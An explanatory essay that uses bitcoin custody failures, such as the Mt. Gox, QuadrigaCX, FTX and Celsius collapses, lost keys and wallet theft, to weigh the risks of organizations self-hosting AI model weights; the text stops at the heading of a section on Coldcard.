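# What cryptocurrency custody failures teach about running powerful AI systems in-house

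## What does it mean to hold a coin, or an AI model, yourself?

Cryptocurrency custody means keeping the secret numbers that control digital coins such as bitcoin. Owners can leave those numbers with a company or guard them personally, and both arrangements have failed often and in public since 2010. Organizations that use artificial intelligence (AI) now face a similar choice between using a model over the internet while its maker runs it and running one on machines they control. Some advocates believe the lesson they draw from crypto applies directly to AI.

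### Keys, and why nobody can undo a payment

Thousands of computers, rather than a bank, keep Bitcoin's records. Each has a copy of the same ledger, a list of every payment so far, which shows how many coins are at each address. An address works a little like an account number, and each one has a private key, a secret number that authorizes spending the coins there. To pay someone, the owner's software combines the key with the payment details to produce a digital signature. Every computer on the network can check that signature, but none can work backward from it to the key, and with roughly 10^77 possible keys, guessing is hopeless.

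The check covers only the mathematics, so a signature from a thief who copied the key looks exactly like one from the owner. Anyone who has the key can move the coin. If the only copy ends up in a landfill, the coin stays visible on the ledger, but no one can spend it. To guard against such a loss, most wallet software (the programs that create and use keys) gives the owner a seed phrase, 12 or 24 ordinary words that let the owner, or anyone else who reads them, rebuild the keys.

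A bank can reverse a card payment because it sits in the middle and can correct its own books. Bitcoin's ledger grows in batches called blocks, and a costly computation ties each block to the one before. Undoing an old payment would mean redoing that computation for its block and every later one, faster than the rest of the network combined. In practice the money comes back only if the recipient signs a new payment. (Some company-issued tokens do have an issuer who can freeze them. Bitcoin has none.)

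### One coin in four places

Suppose Maria buys one bitcoin on an exchange, a company that runs a market in coins and usually stores them for its customers. The exchange is now her custodian, which means it holds the keys and owes her the coin. The balance of 1.0 on her screen is an entry in the exchange's private database. The public ledger shows only an address that belongs to the exchange and probably holds many other customers' coins too. If the exchange goes bankrupt, Maria may be left with a claim in a court case instead of her coin.

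The exchange may first keep her coin in a hot wallet, a store of keys connected to the internet, so that it can sign withdrawals quickly. Software usually signs them without a person looking at each one. An intruder who takes over that software can also sign withdrawals.

Exchanges therefore try to keep only a working balance hot and move the rest to cold storage, where the keys are on devices that never connect to the internet. To spend from cold storage, an employee drafts the payment on an ordinary computer, carries it to the offline device on a memory stick or as a printed code, signs it there and carries the signature back. The procedure is slow. It shuts out attackers who only have network access, but it does much less to stop a dishonest employee, or to keep an honest one from being tricked into signing a false payment. Many firms add multi-signature, which requires signatures from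 a set number of keys, such as two of three, to make a payment.

Maria then withdraws her coin. Her own wallet, on a phone or a small signing device, generates a new key. She gives the exchange the matching address, and the exchange signs a payment to it. She now has self-custody, which means she holds her own private keys. Her coin is no longer at risk if the exchange goes bankrupt, but the exchange's help desk can't help her if she loses the seed phrase. Hot and cold describe where a key is kept, while custodian and self-custody describe who holds it, so a key can be hot or cold under either arrangement. A phone wallet, for instance, is hot self-custody.

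### Weights, and the machines that run them

An AI language model consists mostly of weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model's output is useful. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Most people never have a copy because they use a hosted model, which the provider runs for them. They send it text over the internet, get text back, and pay by the token, a fragment of a word. The American developer Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for its top model, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Self-hosting means running a model on machines the organization controls, whether it owns or rents them. An organization that rents no longer needs the model's provider to run the model, but it still depends on whoever operates the data center.

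Hosting a frontier-class model, one close in ability to the strongest available at the time, takes a lot of memory. The best one available to download in early December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) gives its size as 2.8 trillion weights, of which about 104 billion are active at a time. The model has hundreds of sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few for each token. This saves computation but not memory, because the next token may need any of the others.

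Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, whose weights were released in July 2026. Both models have the same number of weights, so K3's hardware needs should be a good guide. Moonshot AI's data sheet for K3, *Kimi K3*, specifies a format that uses about four bits, or half a byte, per weight. At that size, 2.8 trillion weights take up about 1,400 gigabytes. Hyperstack, a company that rents out AI hardware, measured the actual download at 1,561 gigabytes.

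All of that has to fit in the memory of specialized chips. According to *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) from vLLM, which develops a widely used program for serving models, the easiest set-up is one server with eight Nvidia B300 chips, and the model "can barely fit". Eight B300s hold about 2.3 terabytes, but the text in progress also needs room. The slightly older B200 requires at least 16 chips, because eight hold only about 1.5 terabytes, just short of the file's size. Hyperstack ran the model on 32 H100s, an even older chip, at a rent of $64 an hour, or about $560,000 a year if the machines never stop. For $64, Claude Fable 5.2 provides 1.6 million tokens of output, over a million words, so on cost alone self-hosting at this level makes sense only for heavy, steady use.

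Running a model yourself also takes skilled people. vLLM's *Kimi K3* (2026), a set-up recipe, rates the job "hard". *Serving Kimi K2.5 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM*, a guide to a smaller predecessor from the documentation of the Discoverer computing cluster, covers installation, memory layout, several rounds of tuning and known caveats. Once the model is running, according to the analyst firm theCUBE Research, the owner is also responsible for keys, isolation from other systems, audit logs, patching and paging. Paging means that somebody answers alerts at three in the morning, which implies a rota of engineers rather than one enthusiast.

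### How far the downloadable models trail

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap in days. He took the best downloadable model's score on an index of many tests, then found the day when a publicly available closed model first reached that score. On December 3, 2026, the best downloadable model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The highest-scoring model overall, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368. The lag had been 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on November 4, and by this method it grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better downloadable model. The lag is longer for an organization that wants an American model, since the best downloadable one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

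Three months is probably at the low end of the range. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the average lag for 2026 at four months as of May. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that downloadable models lag by 4 to 6 months on public tests and by 8 to 10 months on private ones, where the questions are secret. One plausible reason is that developers tune their models toward tests they can see.

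The gap is also wider in computer security, the skill that matters most for break-ins. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an October 2026 finding that puts it at 6 to 7 months. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by the British and American governments' AI testing institutes, likewise placed Kimi K3 significantly below the newest frontier models at cyber tasks. A fair estimate of the gap in late 2026 is three to four months on broad public tests and six months or more on secret tests and in security. These comparisons all leave out anything the leading laboratories have built but not released.

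### Public, licensed and private weights

"Running our own model" can describe three quite different situations, and a burglar would find different things in each.

Public weights, often called open weights, are weights that anyone can download, such as those of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Releasing the weights doesn't by itself make a model open source, because the standard definition also requires an account of the training data. Mozilla looked at sixteen notable releases and found that none came with one. Since anyone can download the weights, an intruder would gain nothing by stealing them from an organization that runs the model. The intruder would go for the questions employees typed in, the documents they attached, the stored answers, and any passwords or access tokens that let the model use other systems. An intruder could also take the computing time, which is worth stealing at $64 an hour, or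 take nothing and quietly alter the model or its instructions.

Licensed weights are a provider's secret weights, installed on a customer's own machines under contract. Google sells its Gemini models this way through Google Distributed Cloud, equipment that sits in the customer's building and can run without an internet connection. An intruder could take everything they could take in the public case, plus Google's model. Providers can encrypt the weights so that only approved chips can read them, which makes them harder to steal. The customer is in the position of Maria's exchange, looking after someone else's valuables, and much of the loss from a theft would fall on the provider.

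Private weights are secret weights that an organization trained or adapted itself. Anthropic's customers use Claude Fable 5.2 as a hosted model, but Anthropic holds its private weights. A thief who copied them could run the model without paying and without any safeguards that sit outside the weights. Organizations that are not AI laboratories have private weights too. In 2023, the financial data company Bloomberg trained BloombergGPT, partly on its own archive of financial documents, and did not release it. Models memorize some of the text they are trained on, so a thief who took such weights might also recover pieces of the archive. An organization that downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro and trains it further on internal files also ends up with private weights, perhaps without realizing it.

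### "Not your keys, not your coins"

Bitcoin users have a slogan for Maria's situation before she withdrew: "not your keys, not your coins". The educator Andreas Antonopoulos did much to popularize it, and each exchange collapse has made it more persuasive.

Cason (2026), in *Not Your Keys, Not Your Mind*, applies the custody argument to AI most fully. He argues, from a talk at a bitcoin conference in El Salvador, that a chatbot looks like the user's own assistant while the company behind it controls what it does, just as an exchange showed customers a balance that looked like theirs until withdrawals froze. Because companies answer to shareholders and regulators, he says, they will give way under pressure, however honest their staff. He concludes that only ownership, backed by cryptographic proof of what the system does, can fix the problem. He acknowledges that there can then be "no 'customer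 support' if you screw this up".

Others make similar arguments. After Anthropic switched off two new models under a US government order, Blockchain Commons published an essay by a co-author of TLS 1.0, an early standard for encrypting web traffic. The essay advises, "Own the model. Own the hardware. Own the keys." D-Central, a bitcoin-mining business, applies "the same self-custody principle" to AI and adds that owners must then handle memory, compression and updates themselves. Microsoft (2026) argues in an industry letter that downloadable weights let organizations control their own data and avoid dependence on a single provider.

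Several of these people have something to sell. Cason was speaking for Vora, an AI venture built on this idea, and Microsoft rents out the machines many customers would use to run downloaded models. These interests are a reason to look for independent evidence, though they don't make the claims wrong.

The slogan makes a claim about control and also gives advice. The claim about control is close to true by definition for coins, and it carries over fairly well to public weights, since no provider can revoke a file on somebody else's disk. The advice predicts that people who hold the thing themselves will lose less than people who leave it with a company. Control doesn't guarantee that, because Maria may be worse at guarding a secret than the exchange was. And if a million separate owners all use the same wallet software, one flaw can empty many wallets at once, which is a correlated failure.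 Even if the prediction holds for coins, it may not hold for models, which a thief can copy while the owner still has them. Cason and the others assert it for AI without figures, whereas for coins there are more than fifteen years of public losses to check it against.

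## How often do exchanges fail, and what happens to their customers?

To check the slogan against those losses, we need to know how often companies lose the coins they hold for customers and how often people lose coins they hold themselves. The first rate is easier to find, because an exchange that shuts down leaves behind a dead website and complaints from customers on forums. Tyler Moore, a computer scientist at the University of Tulsa, has counted closures with various co-authors in three studies, which covered 40, 80 and 822 exchanges. In each study, between 40% and 48% of the exchanges had already closed. It is much less clear how many of those closures caused customers to lose their coins.

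### Counting exchanges that haven't failed yet

In *Beware the Middleman*, Moore and Christin examined the trading records of 40 bitcoin exchanges up to January 16, 2013, and found that 18 had closed. They counted an exchange as closed if it had gone at least two weeks without a trade, and they looked for confirmation on bitcoin forums and the Bitcoin wiki. Nine of the 40 had suffered a publicly known breach, and five of those nine later closed. The other 13 closures had no known breach, so ordinary business failure probably explains many of them.

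The 45% closure rate (18 of 40 exchanges) understates the risk, because some of the survivors had only just opened, including one that was less than a month old. Survival analysis, a set of methods common in medical research, accounts for this. An exchange still open after 200 days has a lifetime of at least 200 days, so the analyst includes it for those 200 days and then drops it. For each age, the analyst calculates the share of exchanges reaching that age that then stayed open, and multiplies these shares to get the chance of reaching any later age. By this method, an exchange with average traits had about a 29% chance of closing in its first year. The margin of error is wide, from 12% to 42%, because there were so few exchanges.

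Statisticians call the risk of closing at a given age, among exchanges still open, the hazard. Moore and Christin modeled it like this:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁ × log₂(volume) + β₂ × breached + β₃ × AML)

Here h₀(t) is the baseline hazard for all exchanges of age t, and the rest of the formula is a multiplier that raises or lowers it for a particular exchange. Volume is the average number of bitcoins the exchange trades per day. "Breached" is 1 if the exchange has suffered a breach and 0 if it hasn't, and AML is a score for how strictly its home country applies anti-money-laundering rules. The fitted β for volume was −0.173, and exp(−0.173) is 0.84, so each doubling of volume goes with a 16% lower hazard. A breach multiplied the hazard by 2.36, but with only nine breaches in the data, that could easily be chance. The AML score made no measurable difference.

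### Bigger exchanges last longer, and may attract more thieves

Moore and Christin also modeled the chance that an exchange suffers a breach. Higher trading volume increased this risk instead of reducing it, with each doubling raising the odds of a breach by about 67%. For a one-year-old exchange, the modeled chance of a breach is 20% at 275 bitcoins traded a day and 70% at 5,570.

Together, the two models imply that customers must choose between a small exchange, which is more likely to close, and a large one, which thieves have more reason to attack. Going from 275 bitcoins a day to 5,570 takes a little over four doublings, which cuts the hazard of closing by slightly more than half but more than triples the chance of a breach.

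The evidence about closures is stronger than the evidence about theft. Only one exchange in the sample, Mt. Gox, traded more than 5,570 bitcoins a day, so the 70% figure depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve. Four of the five busiest exchanges had suffered breaches, compared with five of the other 35. But one of those four, Bitcoin Market, had lost its money when PayPal reportedly froze its accounts, and Moore later decided that this didn't count as a breach. Two smaller exchanges were later added to the list of those breached.

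*Revisiting the Risks of Bitcoin Currency Exchange Closure* (Moore, Christin and Szurdi, 2016) provides a better test. It extends the data to 80 exchanges and to March 2015, and it measures each exchange every quarter instead of once for its whole life, because Bitcoin had changed too much for a lifetime average to be very informative. Higher volume again went with survival, and each doubling was associated with 12% lower odds of closing in a given quarter. Volume was not correlated with breaches.

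So large exchanges seem to last longer. They plausibly attract more attacks, since a thief can steal more from them, but these data don't show whether they do. Size can also help an exchange survive a theft, as it did for Binance in 2019 and Bybit in 2025. Both covered customers' losses and stayed open.

### Does a breach finish an exchange?

Moore and colleagues found that 38 of the 80 exchanges they studied had closed and that 25 had suffered breaches (26 in one passage of the paper). They defined a breach as any loss of customers' funds through the operators' negligence or misconduct, including outside hacks, theft by the owners, legal confiscation and accidents. The Polish exchange Bitomat.pl, for example, reportedly lost about 17,000 bitcoins because somebody restarted a server improperly.

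In the quarters when an exchange suffered a breach, it closed 10 times out of 27. In the quarters without one, exchanges closed 28 times out of 520. That is 37% against about 5%, or roughly seven times as often. After allowing for volume and for the passage of time, the model puts the odds of closing at 13 times higher in the quarter of a breach. (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so they grow faster than the chance itself.)

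Breaches may not have caused all of those closures. An owner who plans to disappear with the coins has a reason to announce a hack first, and outsiders often can't tell a real hack from a fake one. Moore and colleagues did not try to separate the two.

The link between breaches and closure looks much weaker in the largest sample. Mukherjee and Moore, in *Cryptocurrency Exchange Closure Revisited (Again)*, studied 822 exchanges listed on the review site Cryptowisser up to the end of 2022 and found that 327, or 40%, had closed. In one of their models, breached exchanges had 2.3 times the odds of having closed, but this result only just passes a lenient statistical test. In the other, a survival model, breaches made no difference to how long exchanges lasted.

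One explanation is that exchanges had grown rich enough to absorb a theft. Another is that the two studies measured different things. Moore and colleagues compared breaches and closures within the same three months, while Mukherjee and Moore tested whether an exchange that had ever suffered a breach was more likely to have closed. Even in the quarterly data, about a third of the closed exchanges had suffered a breach at some point, against a quarter of the open ones, which is only a modest difference. A breach seems to be most dangerous in the weeks after it happens, and an exchange that survives them may do fine. Mukherjee and Moore also had breach records for only 32 of their 822 exchanges, and those records stop in May 2021.

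Other traits mattered more. Exchanges that trade only one cryptocurrency for another, and never handle dollars or euros, closed more often, perhaps because they can more easily avoid regulators or run off with deposits. Mukherjee and Moore's estimates all show a higher risk of closing for these exchanges, but the size of the effect varies widely. Using data to the end of 2022, their summary gives about 60% greater odds of closing, while their survival model gives 39%. For data up to May 2021 they write 752%, apparently by mistake, since the hazard ratio of 7.5 in their table means about 650% greater. They suggest that the gap narrowed because more mainstream exchanges shut in the turbulence of late 2021 and 2022.

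Exchanges also seem to be lasting longer. Moore and colleagues estimated a median lifetime of 796 days, while Mukherjee and Moore estimated nearly seven years. Some of that improvement is probably real, because the yearly chance of closing had already dropped from around 40% in 2012 to around 15% by early 2015. But the method may account for part of it. Mukherjee and Moore had no reliable opening date for 270 exchanges, so they assigned them all December 2016, when the site Cryptowisser launched, which overstates the lifetime of any that opened later. Cryptowisser also probably missed many exchanges that had closed before it launched.

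### What the counts leave out

There is little evidence on how much customers got back when exchanges closed. Moore and Christin found evidence on repayment for 11 of their 18 closures. Five of those exchanges hadn't repaid customers and six said they had. Moore and colleagues found evidence for only 16 of 38 closures. Six of those exchanges repaid nothing, five repaid everything and five repaid part. In both studies, the evidence often came from the operators. Mukherjee and Moore didn't study repayment.

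The counts also give every exchange equal weight. In Moore and Christin's data, Mt. Gox handled an average of 43,230 bitcoins a day, far more than the other 39 exchanges combined, while several handled fewer than five. A failure rate per exchange helps someone choose where to open an account, but it's a poor guide to the share of all coins that custodians lose, because a single failure can account for most of the losses. None of the three studies covers people who hold their own keys, so they can't show whether those people fare better.

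The data include only thefts that somebody disclosed. Moore and Christin's table lists Mt. Gox as an open exchange that had suffered one breach, repaid its customers and faced about half the baseline risk of closing. But according to American prosecutors, thieves had by then been stealing from it for 16 months.

### Four collapses, and the date of the price

The four best-known collapses had different causes, and only one resulted from a break-in by outsiders. All four were unusually large, so they aren't a guide to how common each cause is. Their court cases make it possible to trace the money for years afterward.

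A recovery figure depends on the date used to value the coins. Bankruptcy courts generally turn a debt in coins into a debt in ordinary money, at a price fixed near the start of the case. If bitcoin then rises fivefold before the payout, a customer who recovers the full claim can buy back only a fifth of the coins. The table follows a customer with a claim for one bitcoin. The last column shows how much bitcoin the first main payout was worth when it arrived.

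| Company | Cause | Price used for the claim | First main payout, and price then | Share of claim paid | Bitcoin per coin claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mt. Gox | Theft | ¥749,319 (2018) | July 2024, $54,000 | about 40% | about 0.28, plus some cash |
| QuadrigaCX | Fraud by the founder | about C$6,700 (2019) | 2023, about C$36,000 | about 13% | about 0.02 |
| FTX | Misuse of deposits | about $16,900 (2022) | February 2025, about $95,000 | about 119% | about 0.21 |
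| Celsius | Lending | about $19,900 (2022) | early 2024, about $43,000 | about 58% | about 0.27 |

Anyone who had simply kept the coin, and kept the key safe, would have 1.0 in the last column.

### Mt. Gox: theft

Mt. Gox, in Tokyo, was the world's largest bitcoin exchange when thieves got in. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian Nationals Charged With Hacking One Cryptocurrency Exchange And Illicitly Operating Another* summarizes an indictment alleging that two men gained access in September 2011 to the server where Mt. Gox stored its wallets and their private keys. Over the following years, they and others allegedly transferred out at least 647,000 bitcoins, most of what the customers had. Nobody has proved these charges in court. If they are true, one server held nearly everything an intruder needed, and the exchange kept trading for more than two years while the thefts continued.

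Mt. Gox filed for bankruptcy in February 2014 with about 200,000 bitcoins left. The court valued customers' claims at 50,058 yen per bitcoin, or $483. By June 2018 a bitcoin cost around $6,200 (Fortune, 2018), and the remaining coins were worth more than all the claims. Under the bankruptcy rules the surplus would have gone to the shareholders, including Mark Karpelès, who had run the exchange and was then on trial for embezzlement. Creditors fought to prevent this, and the court moved the case into civil rehabilitation, a more flexible procedure.

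WizSec (2021), an unofficial guide for creditors, explains the new plan. The court revalued each claim at 749,319 yen per bitcoin, plus 97,481 yen for the matching amount of Bitcoin Cash, a coin that split off from bitcoin in 2017. Every creditor would get the first 200,000 yen in full. For the rest, they could take 21% early or wait years for a final rate that WizSec put at 23.6% at best. The trustee would then convert most of the award back into coins at the same fixed prices, regardless of the market price, so creditors shared in the price rise.

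For someone with one bitcoin at Mt. Gox, the early option is worth roughly 336,000 yen, about 40% of the claim. WizSec expected around 30% of that to be paid in cash and the rest as about 0.28 bitcoin. Someone with 100 bitcoins would get only about 15 bitcoins, because the 200,000 yen is a tiny share of such a large claim.

Payment in coins began in July 2024, when a bitcoin cost more than $54,000, according to NBC Chicago's *Mt. Gox begins repaying bitcoin to creditors a decade after exchange's collapse*. The small creditor's 0.28 bitcoin was therefore worth about $15,000, about thirty times what the whole coin was worth when the exchange failed. The gain came from the rise in bitcoin's price, though the bankruptcy helped by stopping customers from selling. An executive at a crypto lender told the broadcaster CNBC that for many customers the bankruptcy was the best investment they had ever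 made. However, a customer who had withdrawn the coin in 2013 and kept it would have had the full $54,000.

One of several causes of the delay was a lawsuit by CoinLab, which originally claimed 1.69 trillion yen, about $16 billion, from the estate. Payments went quickly once they started, and more than 13,000 creditors had been paid by July 16, 2024, according to a trustee's notice in Mondo Visione's *MtGox Co., Ltd* (2024). The remaining payments are taking longer. The estate still had 34,689 bitcoins in October 2025, according to The Block's *Mt. Gox pushes back repayment deadline by another year* (2025). EconoTimes' *Mt. Gox Pushes Creditor Repayment Deadline to Oct. 31, 2027* (2026) reports that the trustee extended the deadline again a year later, partly because many creditors hadn't finished the paperwork. The new deadline is October 31, 2027.

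According to 2019 figures from WizSec, the owners of about 82,500 accounts, with claims to some 90,000 bitcoins, had filed nothing in either proceeding. The trustee tried to contact them and admitted the claims of about 6,500 who replied. People evidently forget exchange accounts as well as seed phrases, but even a bankrupt exchange has a list of its customers and someone to write to them.

### QuadrigaCX: fraud that looked like lost keys

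The Canadian exchange QuadrigaCX shut in January 2019, weeks after its founder, Gerald Cotten, died. At first it looked like a case of lost keys. People said the customers' coins were intact but out of reach because only Cotten had the login credentials.

After a ten-month investigation, the Ontario Securities Commission, the provincial regulator, concluded that the story was false and that Cotten had lost or taken most of the assets before he died, Investment Executive reported. According to Banking Dive, Cotten opened accounts under false names, credited them with money and coins that didn't exist, and traded with his own customers. When prices moved against him, he incurred real losses, and he covered withdrawals with other customers' deposits. BloombergQuint's *Quadriga Downfall Stemmed From Founder's Fraud, Regulators Find* reports that 76,000 investors lost a combined C$169 million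 or more. The commission's staff caution in *QuadrigaCX* that no court or tribunal has tested their findings, and because Cotten was dead, there was no criminal trial.

Lost keys and fraud call for different remedies. If the only problem had been that Cotten alone held the keys, a backup in a lawyer's safe would have let customers recover their money. The backup would have been useless against fraud, because the wallets it opened would have been almost empty. The exchange lacked anyone besides Cotten who could compare the coins it held with the balances customers saw on their screens.

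Customers did worst in this case. In 2023 the bankruptcy trustee, Ernst & Young, paid them about 13 cents on the dollar, valuing their holdings at April 2019 prices. A customer who had held one bitcoin received a little under C$900, when buying another cost about C$36,000.

### FTX: misuse of deposits

FTX was among the largest exchanges in the world when it filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on November 11, 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, also owned a trading firm, Alameda Research. Evidence at his trial in New York showed that FTX's software allowed Alameda's account to fall far below zero, a privilege ordinary customers didn't have. Alameda was in effect borrowing customers' deposits, and the money went to trading, loan repayments, start-up investments, property and political donations. When customers rushed to withdraw in early November, FTX couldn't pay them. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried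 of fraud a year later, and at sentencing the judge put customers' losses at $8 billion.

FTX also protected its private keys poorly. John Ray, the restructuring specialist who took over as chief executive, told the bankruptcy court that managers had used an unsecured group email account to access them. On the day FTX filed for bankruptcy, someone transferred out several hundred million dollars' worth of coins without permission. Good key storage would have protected those coins, but it would not have saved the company, which was already insolvent.

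The bankruptcy court valued FTX customers' claims at prices on the filing date, when bitcoin was near the bottom of a slump at about $16,900. Some assets FTX had bought with the deposits, including a stake in Anthropic, later rose in value. In February 2025, customers with claims of up to $50,000 began to receive about 119% of their claims, including interest. Larger creditors waited longer. By the end of September 2025, customers of the main international exchange had received 78% of their claims, and customers of its American arm had received 95%.

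Customers with small claims on FTX got back the full dollar value their holdings had in November 2022, and news reports often described FTX's customers as fully repaid. But bitcoin cost about $95,000 by the time the first payments went out, so the roughly $20,000 customers received for each bitcoin they had lost bought about a fifth of a bitcoin.

### Celsius: lending

Celsius was a lender rather than an exchange. Customers deposited coins to earn interest, often at rates far above a bank's, and Celsius lent the coins out, sometimes without collateral, or invested them. When crypto prices fell in the spring of 2022, customers wanted their coins back faster than Celsius could recover them. It froze withdrawals on June 12 and filed for bankruptcy in New York a month later, reporting $5.5 billion in debts and $4.3 billion in assets.

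Celsius was dishonest, although a run of this kind can also sink an honest lender. A court-appointed examiner reported in January 2023 that the company had spent at least $558 million buying its own token, which propped up the token's price. Its founder, Alex Mashinsky, later pleaded guilty to fraud and received a 12-year sentence.

Payouts started in early 2024, sooner than in the other three cases. The plan fixed claims at July 2022 prices, with bitcoin at about $19,900, and the first payment covered about 58% of a typical claim. Most of it came in bitcoin and ether, the coin of the Ethereum network, valued at January 2024 prices. Those prices had more than doubled since the filing, so each dollar bought less than half as many coins. Customers also received shares in a new bitcoin-mining company. Further payments brought the total to about 65% by August 2025.

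The most important dispute was over who owned the coins. In January 2023 the judge ruled that, under the terms of use, customers with interest accounts gave Celsius ownership of their coins when they deposited them. This left the holders of about 600,000 accounts, with coins worth $4.2 billion at the time of the filing, as ordinary unsecured creditors. Customers did better if they had used Celsius's custody accounts, which paid no interest and whose terms left ownership with the customer.

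## How do people who hold their own keys lose their coins?

Failures of self-custody are much harder to count than failures of exchanges, because losing a private key produces no bankruptcy filing or letter from a trustee. Researchers have to infer these failures from the public ledger or ask people about them. They also have to distinguish loss, which leaves coins that nobody can spend, from theft, which lets someone else spend them. Some precautions against theft make loss more likely.

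### Coins that nobody can spend

The best-known estimate of lost coins dates from 2017, when Chainalysis, a company that traces payments on public ledgers, sorted the existing bitcoins into groups by age and activity. According to Fortune (2017), it concluded that 2.78 million to 3.79 million bitcoins, or 17% to 23% of those in existence, were gone for good. Newer estimates vary even more. Ledger, which makes devices for storing keys, cites 2025 research by Chainalysis and others that puts the figure at 1.5 to 2 million. *How Many Bitcoin Are Lost?* (2025), an article by the wallet maker OneKey, gives 2.3 to 4 million as the more conservative range and cites a study by the firm Cane Island that put the figure above 6 million.

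The estimates differ so much because the ledger records payments but nothing about the people who make them. A coin whose owner threw away the key looks the same as one whose owner is waiting for a better price. Analysts therefore choose a cut-off, usually five to ten years, and suspect that any coin unmoved for longer is lost. A short cut-off counts coins that savers are still holding, while a long one misses recent losses, so a coin whose key was thrown away last year won't be counted until the 2030s.

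Some coins that appear to be lost are not. Fortune (2024) described a small number of long-dormant wallets that had become active again since 2018, and attributed them to owners who had vowed to hold their coins for a very long time. A single payment is enough to show that a coin wasn't lost, but losses can almost never be confirmed.

The exception is a burn address, which somebody makes up, for example by spelling out a message, instead of deriving it from a private key. Coins sent there can never be spent. El Khatib and Legout (2025), in *Bitcoin Burn Addresses*, searched all 1.28 billion addresses used up to April 2024. They trained a small model to pick out addresses that looked handmade, checked its candidates by eye, and identified 7,905 burn addresses. These held 3,197.61 bitcoins, about a thousandth of Chainalysis's low estimate. Three addresses held more than 99% of that, and the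 largest sums came from people who destroyed coins on purpose to create new tokens. Provable losses are therefore tiny and mostly deliberate, and the rest of the estimated losses depend on the cut-off.

The estimates are also a poor guide to the risk for somebody who buys a coin today. Blockworks counts 1.457 million coins that haven't moved since before bitcoin had an exchange price. About a million of them probably belong to Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's unidentified creator. If Chainalysis treated all of these as lost, they account for between 38% and 52% of its total. A bitcoin cost less than a dollar until 2011, so people had little reason to look after their coins. Owners have more reason now, but they still get locked out. Stefan Thomas, a programmer, has a couple of password guesses left on the wallet that holds his coins.

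Someone with a sufficiently large quantum computer could work out the private keys of some old addresses from information on the ledger and take the coins, including coins whose owners have lost their keys. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) sets out the options that Bitcoin's users are debating. They could leave the rules alone and let the attacker take the coins, limit how quickly dormant coins can move, or make coins unspendable unless their owners move them to a safer kind of address by a deadline. The last option would give a reliable count of lost coins, because every owner who still had a key would have a strong reason to use it, but owners who missed the deadline would lose their coins permanently.

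### What the theft figures count

The fullest figures on theft again come from Chainalysis's review of 2025, republished by Asia Times. Chainalysis counted 158,000 thefts from personal wallets that year, up from 54,000 in 2022, while the number of victims rose from 40,000 to at least 80,000. Thieves took $713 million from personal wallets in 2025, less than half of the $1.5 billion taken in 2024. The 2025 average was about $8,900 per victim, although a few very large thefts probably raise it.

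Chainalysis identifies these incidents by combining suspicious patterns on the ledger with reports from victims and other companies. Its review doesn't define exactly when two thefts count as one incident. There were about two incidents per victim in 2025, so someone with several wallets presumably counts more than once. The number of victims, which doubled while the number of incidents tripled, is probably the better measure.

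Even a doubling may not mean that holding your own keys has become more dangerous. Chainalysis thinks the likely reason is that more people own crypto, and if the number of owners also doubled, each owner's risk stayed the same. Of the networks for which the company calculates theft rates per 100,000 active wallets, Ethereum and Tron had the highest in 2025. Solana had the most victims, about 26,500, but a lower rate because so many people use it. Without the same rates for earlier years, it's impossible to tell whether an individual's risk has gone up.

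Many thefts are never counted, because a theft looks like an ordinary payment on the ledger and is noticed only if the victim complains or the pattern stands out. Chainalysis calls its figures lower bounds and says the true number of thefts is probably far greater. DL News reported in 2025 that the company had only just developed its methods. Its estimates are also still changing. In mid-2025, its figure for personal wallets' share of all crypto stolen in 2022 was 10%, according to Fintech News Switzerland. By December it was 7.3%.

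The full-year total for 2026 is not yet available, but thieves took nearly $116 million within a few days that summer by exploiting a flaw in one brand of device. That is about a sixth of the total for 2025.

### Phishing, doctored software and stolen backups

In a phishing attack, the thief poses as someone the victim trusts. In the simplest version, the thief asks for the seed phrase. Many owners now know not to give that away, so thieves often ask for a signature instead. On Ethereum and similar networks, an owner can sign an approval that lets somebody else move tokens later. The key never leaves the wallet, and the owner may think they are just logging in to a website. An approval can also be unlimited, covering everything the owner has of that token. *From Social Engineering to Quantum Threats* (2023) summarizes research that put the prevalence of unlimited approvals at 60%. Criminals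 sell kits for collecting such signatures, and *SoK* (2023), a survey of wallet security, includes several of them in a table of 84 notable attacks.

In September 2025, one such attack ended unusually well for the victim, who had a $13 million account at Venus, an automated lending service. The attackers used a compromised copy of the video-call program Zoom to get into the victim's computer, then manipulated the victim into making them a delegate, with power to act on the account. A monitoring company had noticed suspicious activity 18 hours before the theft. Venus paused its whole service within 20 minutes of the theft and recovered everything within 12 hours. The victim got the money back because Venus could pause its service, which no one could have done for bitcoin in a personal wallet.

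Thieves can also steal keys through doctored wallet software. In December 2025 attackers published a doctored update of Trust Wallet's browser extension that passed on users' seed phrases, and they took at least $7 million. Browsers install such updates automatically, so the victims hadn't done anything careless. The company promised to refund them. In 2023 thieves took over $100 million from users of another program, Atomic Wallet, but how they got the keys remains unclear.

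Owners who worry about losing a seed phrase sometimes save it in a password manager, a program that stores secrets in an encrypted vault. In 2022 intruders copied customers' vaults from LastPass, one of the most popular password managers. Each vault was only as secure as its master password, because the thieves could guess passwords on their own machines for as long as they liked without being locked out. Changing the master password afterward didn't protect the stolen copy, so customers had to move their coins to new keys to keep them safe. In a 2025 court filing, American investigators linked a theft of about $150 million in cryptocurrency to keys that the victim had stored in a password manager breached in 2022.

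### Coldcard: a flaw that careful owners shared

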